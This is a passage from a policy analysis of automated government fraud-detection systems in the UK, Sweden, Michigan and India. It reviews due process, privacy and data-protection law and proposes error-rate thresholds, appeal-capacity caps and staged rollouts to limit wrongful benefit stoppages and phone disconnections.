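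DWP treated the nationality result as a reason to retrain the program, but judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal and kept the program running. The result looks worse on Amsterdam's measure, which compares how often members of each group are wrongly referred. If referrals are equally accurate for two groups but one group is referred 2.27 times as often, its members are also wrongly referred about 2.27 times as often, which is a larger gap than the one that led Amsterdam to end its project.

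DWP has a reasonable defence, because the harm is much smaller. A person reviews every referral, and the median delay for a genuine claimant is one day. But an internal assessment in February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the public saw it only after a freedom-of-information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The benefit is also small. Schofield reported that the program had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests.

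The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, later reviewed the program and ended its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it that nationality is not a risk factor in the program. This is weak reassurance, because a program can still refer foreigners more often by using details that correlate with nationality. Smart Check did not use nationality either. The IMA and DWP also discussed the department's published assessment, but the IMA's summary does not mention the figure of 2.27.

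### HMRC's approved pilot and altered rollout

British law required HMRC to test its use of travel data in a pilot, and a cross-government board reviewed the results. But when the board gave its final approval in July 2025, HMRC had not told it about the plans to drop the payroll check and lengthen the letter. The board therefore approved the data sharing based on evidence from a process that HMRC no longer planned to use.

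The board's remit did not cover how HMRC treated families once it had the data, so HMRC did not think it had to report the changes. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It now asks agencies every year to declare any changes.

HMRC could also have caught the problem by checking a sample of its early enquiries. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and more than 22,000 in the next seven. If staff had stopped after the first 2,000 and fully investigated a random 100, they would probably have found that more than half of those claimants were eligible. Instead, HMRC monitored the number of ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, and had no targets for how it treated claimants.

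Counting the first results to arrive would have been misleading in a different way. By the end of December 2025, HMRC had settled 93% of the eligible families' cases but only 10% of the ineligible ones. Among the cases settled by then, the eligible share would have been about 94%, compared with a final figure of 59%. A sample is useful only once staff have settled every case in it.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 cases a week. Staff checked the quality of every case and followed up with calls to claimants. Six weeks at that pace produces 300 cases, enough for a useful estimate of the error rate before HMRC expands the scheme further.

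### Sweden's ignored inspection

Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate over claims for pay while caring for a sick child. In 2018 a government inspectorate examined the program and concluded that it did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the program.

The inspectorate's data for 2017 included about 1,000 claims that the agency had picked at random and about 5,000 that the program had picked, which made it possible to compare the program's choices with claimants in general. Journalists obtained the data and published an analysis in 2024, which found that the program disproportionately picked women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The agency suspended the program in 2025, about seven years after the inspectorate's warning. The inspection took place after the program was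 in use, and the delay in acting on it did more damage than any weakness in the method.

### Michigan's auditors looked for missed fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency was audited repeatedly. In 2011 the state's Auditor General criticised the agency for failing to catch overpayments and fraud during the recession, and estimated the cost at US$260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Two years later the agency introduced MiDAS, the software that generated fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an audit published in January 2017, at least the fifth critical one since 2011, faulted the agency for not pursuing employers who owed it money.

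A later audit did examine errors in the software, but mainly those that favoured fraudsters. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the auditors found the agency had undercalculated penalties at least 49.4% of the time, which may have cost it US$840 million. The auditors also checked 25 cases of misrepresentation and found that the agency had set the penalty wrongly, or not at all, in 84% of them. Even a sample this small is informative, because if the cases were chosen at random, the true share was probably between 64% and 95%. Checking a random 25 of the automatic fraud findings in late 2013 would have exposed MiDAS's errors just as clearly.

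The best evidence of false accusations came from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own review, after it had collected the money. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the first results did not come out until December 2016. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases, and by May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

That was about half the rate in the first results, which covered only findings the software had made alone. An auditor who sampled only one group would have badly misjudged the total. In 2022 the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement, Bridge Michigan reported.

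### Who can do the checking

The Amsterdam investigation is a practical model for checking a system that holds private data. The journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and sent back only totals for each group. C-DOT could do the same for ASTR. A university or the national auditor could ask how many flagged lines belonged to women, how many came from groups of two or three faces, and how many holders proved they were genuine, without seeing any photographs.

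This method relies on the agency to report the results honestly and keep good records. Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce its own split between training and test cases, although the main results held. An agency should therefore save a fixed copy of its data and program before an audit begins. Some agencies have no results to check. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its program disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its program for bias.

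People who challenge an automated decision also seem to succeed more often when they can examine evidence about the system. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the cases with a result, people with full or partial access to such evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. This doesn't prove that access wins cases, since people with strong cases may be more likely to get it and weak cases may never reach court. Stewart also coded all the cases alone.

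Stewart proposes letting people change the information about themselves to see whether the decision changes. A subscriber flagged by ASTR could then submit a new photograph and ask whether it still matched the other line. A genuine lookalike might use this to show that the match was weak. A fraudster could use the same service to find photographs that escape detection, so the department would have to limit attempts or let a licensed representative run the test, which Stewart suggests for high-risk uses.

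Governments usually discover these errors late. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that people had campaigned to stop. Their owners had abandoned 24, mostly after putting them into use. The study relied on public records, so it would miss systems that officials quietly dropped after a bad test. In Arkansas, the state gave up a program that cut disabled people's home-care hours only after three years of effort by patients, lawyers and journalists.

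## What do courts and statutes require of automated enforcement?

Officials in most of these cases found their errors only after people had lost money or service. Courts and legislatures have imposed duties that could reveal such errors sooner. Governments may have to warn people and hear their side before they lose something, keep intrusions proportionate and open to checking, involve a person in the decision, or assess a system before using it. Each duty binds only the governments subject to it, so a Dutch ruling does not bind India's telecom department, though Indian judges often draw on foreign cases.

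### Notice and a hearing before the loss

The US Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking property without due process of law, and courts count benefits promised by statute as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing close to a trial before stopping welfare payments. Courts now use the more flexible test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

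George Eldridge received disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote to tell him why it meant to stop his payments. He replied that he was still disabled, and the agency stopped them anyway. Eldridge sued, arguing that a hearing should have come first. The Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest: how much the person stands to lose.
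2. The risk of error: how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how much extra safeguards would help.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work that the extra safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought his need was less desperate than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and claimants who won got full back pay. A final decision, however, took more than a year. The Court considered the risk of error low because the decision rested mainly on doctors' reports and claimants could see their files. It also expected hearings before every cutoff to be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and were all sleeping in one bed.

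The two sides also argued over error rates. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that reached one stage of appeal, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was careless.

#### A phone line under the test

The closest American case to a phone disconnection concerns gas and electricity. The law journal note *Due Process Restraints Upon Termination of Service by a Municipal Utility* describes how a city-owned utility in Memphis cut off customers who disputed their bills and refused to pay. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the customers by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division et al. v. Craft et al*. The ruling requires a public utility to tell customers how to dispute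 a bill and, before cutting them off, to let them present their case to an employee who can correct it. Due process binds governments, so the rule doesn't apply to a private phone company acting on its own, but it probably does apply to one that cuts lines on a state's orders.

If an American state ran a system like ASTR with India's procedures, the private interest would be substantial, because missed calls and login codes can't be restored later the way benefits can be repaid. But a subscriber can buy another SIM cheaply, so the main loss would be the number and whatever depends on it.

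The risk of error is harder to judge because nobody outside the government knows the error rate of the ASTR software that flags subscribers. Eldridge's case rested on reports by doctors who had examined him. He also got a summary of the evidence against him, while Indian subscribers never see the match that flagged them. Re-verification removes much of the risk of error if the notice reaches the subscriber, and adding a letter or a visit to the text message would make that more likely at modest cost.

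The government's interest also differs from that in Eldridge's case, where each month of delay cost the state a benefit payment. Leaving a phone line open costs the state almost nothing, but a fraudster may use it to rob people within days. The argument for acting quickly is therefore strong when victims have just reported a number, but weak when a number has been used for ten years without trouble and was flagged because of the subscriber's photograph.

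India's ordinary re-verification would probably count as a chance to be heard, but it might not give adequate notice. Suspending a line bought the previous day might be acceptable if officials settled disputes quickly, since the subscriber would not yet rely on it much. An emergency suspension with no maximum length would be much harder to defend.

Even U.S. law has not settled how quickly a hearing must follow. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that Wayne County had to offer owners a hearing within two weeks of seizing their cars. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Culley v. Marshall* that owners facing forfeiture are entitled to a timely final hearing but not a separate early one, so the two-week limit probably no longer stands.

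#### What the MiDAS cases decided

Michigan residents falsely accused of fraud through MiDAS sued the officials responsible. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the due process claim in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). At that stage, the court had to assume the complaint was true. The plaintiffs alleged that claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion, and that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

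The court applied the *Mathews* factors and gave weight to the alleged 93% error rate. The agency pointed to its appeals process, but the court held that an appeal after the loss is not enough when the agency's established procedure caused the loss.

A judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and four plaintiffs remained. The evidence from both sides showed that none of them had lost payments they were receiving at the time. Each had received notices and 30 days to protest, and the state had taken their money or refused new benefits months or years later. In 2023 the same appeals court therefore granted the two remaining supervisors immunity, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It left open whether the questionnaires and notices had violated due process. It also did not rule on the most damaging failure, the sending of notices to accounts nobody checked,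 because the appeal did not cover that complaint.

People who sued the state itself did better. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to allow claims for damages under the state constitution. Grant Bauserman had protested on time against a demand for US$19,910, but six months later the agency took his tax refund. It eventually declared its decisions void and returned the money. The majority held that ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy for a seizure without due process. If it had found them adequate, a Michigan agency that wrongly took money would have risked little more than having to return it.

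An appeal must also exist in practice. Madisonville, Kentucky, condemned a mobile home for mould and gave its owner 30 days to submit repair plans, according to inversecondemnation's *The predeprivation hearing required by due process can't just exist on paper* (2025). The local ordinance promised a hearing before an appeals board, but the city admitted it had no such board. The Sixth Circuit found the promise "illusory" and sent the case back for trial, as McDonald Hopkins' *Sixth Circuit offers a primer to municipalities considering razing nuisance properties* describes.

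#### Statutes and Indian law

A US statute requires more than the Constitution does for some data matching. Since 1988, federal agencies and states that match claimants against federal records have generally had to verify a match independently before they stop or cut a federal benefit. They must also tell the person what they found and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days. A similar rule in Britain would have required HMRC to check the flight data against other evidence before stopping any child benefit.

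Indian courts require fair hearings under the principles of natural justice, which they often read into rules that do not mention them. In *State Bank of India v. Rajesh Agarwal* (2023), the Supreme Court held that banks must give borrowers notice and a chance to respond before classifying their accounts as fraudulent, although the central bank's directions did not provide for this. A subscriber whose number goes onto a government list of suspected fraud could make a similar argument. However, courts accept a hearing after the event in urgent cases, so an emergency suspension would not automatically be unlawful.

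### Proportionality and transparency

A government can intrude too far even if it gives everyone a hearing. In Europe, the main safeguard against this is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in 46 countries. An interference must have a basis in law and be necessary for a legitimate aim, and it is necessary only if it is proportionate to that aim.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) applied Article 8 to a welfare fraud system. SyRI let Dutch agencies combine 17 categories of data about residents, including work, tax, housing and benefits. A program replaced names with codes and gave each case points for risk indicators, such as signs that two people who claimed to live apart shared a home. Cases above a cutoff went to government analysts, who decided which to report as worth investigating.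 The state did not have to tell the people concerned and could keep a report for up to two years. It kept the indicators secret because it feared fraudsters would adapt.

The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify the legislation's aim. But it held that the law failed to strike a fair balance, because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. People could not defend themselves against a report they did not know about. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and without seeing the indicators the court could not tell whether the system was biased against poor people or immigrants. No independent reviewer checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used.

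The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests:

- It struck down only the provisions on SyRI and left the general power to share data between agencies.
- It found a risk of discrimination, without finding that SyRI had discriminated.
- It did not order the state to disclose the risk model.
- It did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

The state did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) conclude that the ruling has few formal consequences for other systems and that a more transparent system might survive a legal challenge. They add that SyRI seems never to have found much fraud, which made it easy to give up.

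American courts have sometimes accepted more secrecy. Stewart reports that in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the use of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, in criminal sentencing, although the court recognised the score's opacity as a problem.

#### Privacy and internet access in India

India's equivalent protection comes from *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that the Constitution protects privacy. Under the resulting test, an intrusion needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. One judge added that there must be safeguards against abuse.

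In a 2018 follow-up judgment more directly relevant to phone lines, the Supreme Court quashed the telecom department's 2017 order that every subscriber re-verify with Aadhaar. It held that the order was not backed by any law, and that misuse of SIMs by a few people did not justify burdening the entire population. ASTR raises both issues because it searches every subscriber's photograph to find a small minority of lines, and the search still rests on circulars and licence terms.

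The government can reasonably reply that people ASTR does not flag have to do nothing, that it uses photographs operators already hold, and that Parliament authorised biometric identification of subscribers in the Telecommunications Act 2023. But permission to identify a customer who buys a SIM does not obviously cover a search that compares that customer with everyone else. The lack of a clear legal basis is probably the best ground for a challenge. To show that the search is proportionate, the department would have to show that it achieves enough to justify the harm to genuine subscribers, which it could hardly do without an error rate.

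*Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020) concerned the internet shutdown in Kashmir that began in August 2019. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, so any restriction must be proportionate. It also held that governments must publish shutdown orders, review them periodically and not leave them in force indefinitely. The Court did not declare internet access itself a fundamental right or order the government to restore service.

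That case was about whole areas losing service, but its reasoning should matter at least as much for one person, since someone who loses a line while everyone else stays connected is also cut off from work and speech. The ban on indefinite suspension fits India's emergency suspensions of individual numbers especially well. The requirement to publish orders would need adapting, because a public list of suspected fraudsters would harm innocent people. Instead, each disconnected subscriber needs an individual order that gives reasons.

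### Limits on decisions made only by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Governments usually rely on the last exception, so for them Article 22 mainly requires passing a law with safeguards before automating such decisions.

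Agencies can try to avoid Article 22 by having one body's software flag a person and another body formally act. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

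If an EU country ran a system like ASTR, its government could not simply say that phone companies made the decisions, because the companies would have little choice but to act on the list. The government could still argue that a flag only starts a check. The Dutch court rejected a version of this argument in the SyRI case, finding that a report had a significant effect on a person even if no penalty followed. It did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22, because it had already found the legislation unlawful on other grounds. The GDPR also does not cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

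Under Article 22, a reviewer who only approves the software's output does not count as real human involvement. Even real involvement does not guarantee accuracy, since Michigan made mistaken fraud findings in cases where people took part.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information, including biometric data used to identify someone, so a cutoff based on a face match would be harder to justify than one based on flight records. Because these protections can come after the decision, they do little for a family that has already lost its benefit.

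India's data protection law contains no equivalent of Article 22.

### Duties before deployment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring checks before anyone loses anything. It classes as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. It also covers remote biometric identification, where a system identifies people by comparing them with a database without their active involvement, in the same high-risk class. ASTR's search of stored photographs would probably count as remote biometric identification, but a one-to-one check, like the face match before Indian women collect food packages, does not.

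Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them, manage their risks and state their accuracy in the instructions for users. Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. The assessment describes which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The body must notify a regulator of the results and, in most cases, put a summary in a public EU database.

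At least two people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border agencies. This would help catch any lookalikes that ASTR wrongly matched, if the reviewers had good photographs. It would not help subscribers who lost their lines because they missed a notice.

The Act has a large gap because its definition of AI leaves out simple programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's fixed rules for finding fraud, though these were two of the most harmful systems in this history.

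The high-risk duties have also not started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used for benefits and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

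#### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, agencies would explain these decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024.

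Parliament has made a smaller change to privacy law, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and larger businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make using computer programs, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The rule covers any computer program, so it would have applied to Robodebt. The privacy policy would have disclosed that software was calculating debts, but not that the calculation was wrong.

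#### India's data protection law

India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The government issued the rules in November 2025 and gave organisations until May 2027 to comply with most duties.

Even then, the Act will do little for a subscriber flagged by ASTR. The Act requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. But processing to prevent or detect an offence, or any other breach of the law, is exempt from that duty and from people's rights to see and correct their data. The main duty left is to keep the data secure. The government may also exempt whole agencies on grounds such as national security and public order.

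These exemptions stop a fraudster from demanding a copy of the evidence against him, since telling a suspect about an investigation could ruin it. But they also remove the duty to keep accurate records where an error is most likely to cost someone their phone line, even though keeping accurate records could not ruin an investigation.

The Act has already made outside scrutiny harder by widening the privacy exemption in the Right to Information Act. The telecom department had cited this exemption when it refused to release the ASTR contract. Officials can now use it to refuse any request for personal information, though a general provision still lets them release the information if the public interest outweighs the harm.

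### Error rates and numbers

None of these rules requires a government to publish how often its system flags the wrong person. Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier must declare accuracy figures to the agency using the system, but the agency need not give them to the public. The US matching statute requires agencies to record what they know about the accuracy of the records they compare, in agreements the public can request. This covers errors in the records but not wrong matches like the one in Telangana.

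None of them caps the number of people an agency can act on at once, either. The British legislation that made HMRC run a pilot before its full use of travel data comes closest. It kept the first stage small but did not limit the rollout.

Judges can indirectly lead states to measure error rates. To prove that an intrusion is proportionate, a state needs to know how many innocent people are affected, and in the SyRI case the Dutch court counted the state's secrecy against it. Judges can do this only if somebody sues, usually after the harm has occurred.

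Scale is harder to account for, and the *Mathews* test can even work against the people affected. The test treats the risk of error as a share of cases, so a 1% error rate counts the same whether an agency acts on 1,000 people or 8.8 million. But the total cost of hearings rises with the number of cases and counts in the government's favor, so an agency has a stronger argument for denying prior hearings when it cuts off more people at once.

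## How should error rates, appeals and scale limit deployment?

The law sets no maximum error rate or batch size, so an agency has to work out its own limits. The easiest place to start is a single flagged line.

### How sure an agency should be before it cuts a line

Let *p* be the probability that a line is fraudulent, *Lw* the harm of cutting it if it is genuine, and *Lf* the harm that cutting it prevents if it is fraudulent. On average, cutting does more good than harm if

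*p* × *Lf* > (1 − *p*) × *Lw*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *Lw* / (*Lw* + *Lf*).

If a wrongful cutoff is as harmful as leaving a fraudulent line open, *p* must exceed one half. If it is four times as harmful, *p* must exceed 0.8, and if it is ten times as harmful, *p* must exceed 0.91.

*p* is the probability at the moment of the cutoff, so it should take account of anything the agency has learned since the flag. For the hypothetical operator in the first section, 49% of flagged lines were fraudulent, but the share rose to 91% among those whose holders then failed re-verification. With a bar of 0.8, the operator may not cut lines on the flag alone but may cut them once the holder fails re-verification. The 91% figure assumes that only one genuine holder in ten fails. If half of them fail because the notices are poor, *p* is only 66% and the cutoffs are no longer justified.

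*Lf* is also smaller than it looks, because it includes only the harm prevented by disconnecting this particular line. A gang with many spare SIMs may lose no more than an hour's work.

Applying the rule in reverse to an agency's decision shows how it has implicitly weighed the two harms. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible family, so stopping payments at once made sense only if wrongly stopping a family's benefit did no more than about 1.6 times as much harm as paying an ineligible family during the enquiry. In the rollout, the ineligible share was 38%, so wrongly stopping a payment had to do less than two-thirds as much harm as paying an ineligible family.

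According to the National Audit Office, HMRC instead compared the 61% with the 50% that its other child benefit checks achieved and the roughly 40% that its tax credit checks achieved. HMRC also estimated that the project would prevent £14 of fraud and error for each £1 spent, when the Treasury usually expects at least £3. Neither comparison includes harm to eligible families.

Even if nobody can measure these harms precisely, an agency can still judge many systems by trying a range of weights. If reasonable people put the ratio of *Lw* to *Lf* between two and ten, the bar lies between 67% and 91%. A system that is right 98% of the time passes at every ratio in that range, and one that is right 40% of the time fails. The choice of weights matters only for systems that are right between 67% and 91% of the time.

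Another objection is that the state should not harm an innocent person to protect others, whatever the ratio. Raising *Lw* can account for the view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but not for an absolute right not to be harmed this way, so the threshold is best treated as a necessary condition. A system that fails it should not run, and even if a system passes, the state still owes people the notice and hearing the law requires.

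#### Who sets the weights

India's telecom department should not set *Lw* alone, because it reports cutoffs as successes and bears almost none of the harm from wrongful ones. HMRC's experience shows why. Before the rollout, its staff assessed the harm to eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". Some of those families later described a sudden loss of income and demands for large volumes of bank statements or medical records.

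Parliament or an independent regulator would be a better judge, and should publish the ratio it chooses. It needs to hear from both people who were wrongly disconnected and people who lost their savings to scammers, since hearing from only one group would skew the ratio.

#### What an average hides

Suppose ASTR flags 100,000 lines. Of these, 90,000 come from sellers who reused one photo many times, and 98% of those lines are fraudulent. The other 10,000 come from pairs of similar faces, and only 40% are fraudulent. The average *p* is 0.92, above the bar of 0.8, but disconnecting every line would cut off 6,000 genuine subscribers in the smaller category to catch 4,000 fraudsters. The department should apply the bar to each category separately and disconnect only the sellers' lines.

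*Lw* also varies between subscribers. It may be ten times *Lf* or more for a household with one phone, or for an older person whose bank deals with her only by phone. A bar set for the average subscriber is therefore too low for the people who would suffer most.

Protecting everyone equally from wrongful disconnection can require different similarity thresholds for different groups. If the software confuses women with one another more often than men, a single threshold means that a flagged woman is more likely to be innocent than a flagged man, other things being equal. Giving women the same protection means requiring a closer match for them. This treats the sexes differently, but a single threshold already produces different results for them.

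### Capping each batch by the capacity to correct it

A system that passes the threshold will still cut off some genuine subscribers, so the agency has to be able to reverse its mistakes about as fast as it makes them. Let *C* be the number of appeals it can decide in a week, *q* the share of cutoffs that are correct, *g* the share of wrongly cut subscribers who appeal and *h* the share of fraudsters who do. The largest weekly batch is

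*C* / [(1 − *q*)*g* + *qh*].

If 10% of the agency's cutoffs are wrong, half of the wrongly cut subscribers appeal and no fraudsters do, then 5% of cutoffs lead to an appeal. If the agency can decide 2,000 appeals a week, the cap is therefore 40,000 lines a week.

| Correct cutoffs | Wrongly cut who appeal | Fraudsters who appeal | Largest weekly batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 40,000 |
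| 90% | 50% | 5% | about 21,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | about 14,300 |
| 70% | 50% | 0% | about 13,300 |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 200,000 |

The last row shows a flaw. When fewer wrongly disconnected people appeal, the agency may cut more lines, so it could raise its own cap by making appeals harder. A 10% appeal rate is realistic. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, while only 4,955 cases from the same period had gone through appeals, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Even if all of those appeals came from people wrongly accused, only about 10% of the wrongly accused had appealed.

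The agency should therefore calculate the cap as if every wrongly cut subscriber will appeal, which halves it from 40,000 to 20,000. Some appeal staff would then have spare time, which they could use to check random cutoffs that nobody has challenged.

If the agency exceeds the cap, the delay keeps growing. Suppose it cuts 60,000 lines a week instead of the 40,000 allowed under the same assumptions. It receives 3,000 appeals a week and decides 2,000, so after ten weeks 10,000 people are waiting and a new appellant can expect to wait five weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about institutions that receive large numbers of AI-written filings, argues that an institution with an explicit cap on the cases it admits can promise a decision time and be held to it. But it warns that limits on how many cases each person may submit are much harder to justify for courts, where access is a right. For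 phone lines, the cap should apply to the government's cutoffs, not to subscribers' appeals.

An office can usually handle fewer cases than its nominal capacity suggests. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a US court found that Missouri's food-aid call centre was so congested that it violated due process. Applicants had to complete an interview, and about half of all denials were for failing to do so. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) explains that the standard staffing formula underestimates congestion because it assumes callers who give up never call back. People who need food do call again, so a backlog creates more calls. The interviews also lead to further calls about missing documents.

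HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about its 23,794 enquiries, or nearly one for each family. Disconnected subscribers would probably also call, using borrowed phones. If an average appeal takes 1.5 contacts, an office that can handle 2,000 contacts a week can decide about 1,330 appeals a week, and the cap of 40,000 falls to about 26,700.

In India, reports from the public led operators to cut off roughly 50,000 lines a week between February and mid-July 2026. If 90% of those cutoffs were correct and everyone wrongly cut off appealed, the department would need to decide 5,000 appeals a week. It has not published the share of cutoffs that were correct or the number of disputes its regional offices can settle, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is over the cap.

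Whether a phone line stays connected during an appeal matters as much as how long the appeal takes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) grades appeal procedures from 0 to 3. A procedure that leaves the burden and costs with the recipient scores 1. A score of 2 requires the agency to suspend the sanction during the review, and a 3 also requires it to bear the costs of its errors.

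Suspending the sanction completely during an appeal would be hard, because every fraudster could then keep a line by appealing. If every fraudster and everyone wrongly cut off appealed, the cap would fall to 2,000 lines a week. Restoring part of the service during an appeal, such as incoming calls and texts, would help honest subscribers and give fraudsters much less reason to appeal.

### Why one wrong rule differs from many clerical errors

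Suppose clerks make 8.8 million decisions, each with a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the clerks will make about 88,000 mistakes, and the total will rarely differ from this by more than 600. Now suppose one program makes all the decisions, and there is a 1% chance that its rule is wrong for everyone. The expected number of mistakes is still 88,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 8.8 million. An appeals office that planned for 88,000 mistakes will be overwhelmed if the rule is wrong.

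In practice, rules are rarely wrong for everyone, but their errors come in bulk and tend to hit the same people. Someone who gets a careless clerk can try another shop. A subscriber whom ASTR has confused with a lookalike may be falsely matched at every operator, because they all send their photos to one system, and the limit check could stop her from buying a replacement. Her relatives may lose their lines in the same week, leaving her without a phone to borrow.

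Errors caused by a single rule are also easier to repair. Once HMRC had brought back a simplified payroll check, it automatically restored 5,327 families' payments by the middle of November. To fix the same number of unrelated clerical errors, staff would have had to reopen every file. But an agency can make such a repair only if it recorded why it made each cutoff and can still undo the loss, and phone operators can't easily return a number they have given to somebody else.

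A practice that is reasonable at small scale can cause harm at large scale. HMRC told the auditors that stopping payments immediately was in line with its similar small-scale checks. It opened about 85 enquiries a week on average during the pilot and 5,240 in the busiest week of the rollout, about 60 times as many.

#### Staged rollout

An agency can limit the damage from a bad rule by starting small and expanding only after staff have settled every case in the previous stage. It might act on 300 lines, then 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000. If 40% of the flags are wrong, the first stage harms 120 people and the agency stops there. Each stage has to use the same staff, letters and data as the next, which HMRC's pilot did not.

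Four stages would take at least eight months under India's ordinary 60-day procedure, not counting appeals. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 cases a week and raised this to 100 in late April. At 100 a week, it would need more than four and a half years to repeat the first rollout. It plans to speed up depending on performance, and it should decide beforehand which results would justify that.

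#### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts new cutoffs once a threshold set in advance is reached, without anyone having to decide. This matters because officials who have promised savings will usually find reasons to delay a halt. With Thailand's SIM deadline, the default was to proceed, and the deadline took effect because a board could not meet to postpone it.

The audit office's weekly figures show that calls from claimants stayed at or below about 10% of open enquiries until late September 2025, then reached 13% in the week of 29 September. If HMRC had set a limit of 10% and stopped the rollout at the end of that week, it would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions, or 60% of the total. At the rollout's overall error rate, about 8,400 of those suspensions affected eligible families.

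A good limit is easy to pick in hindsight. A 15% limit would not have stopped the project until the week of 27 October, when HMRC was already halting new enquiries. A 9% limit would have stopped it in August. That looks like a false alarm but would probably have been right, since HMRC had already dropped the payroll check.

Calls are a fast signal but a crude one, and disconnected phone subscribers will find it harder to call than parents did. The telecom department would do better with several triggers, any of which stops the cutoffs:

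- a random sample shows that *p* has fallen below the bar in any category
- the oldest undecided appeal is more than, say, seven days old
- the share of flagged subscribers who reply to notices drops sharply, which may mean that the messages are not arriving

#### Independent sign-off

Whoever approves each expansion should not be rewarded for the number of cutoffs. The approval should cover the whole process, including the letters and the staff, and lapse if any of it changes. Britain's cross-government board approved HMRC's data sharing without looking at what HMRC did to families afterwards. Before the restart, HMRC gave control of the process to its Operational Excellence Directorate, which supports customer service improvements and had to confirm that the process was ready. This is an improvement, though the directorate is still part of HMRC.

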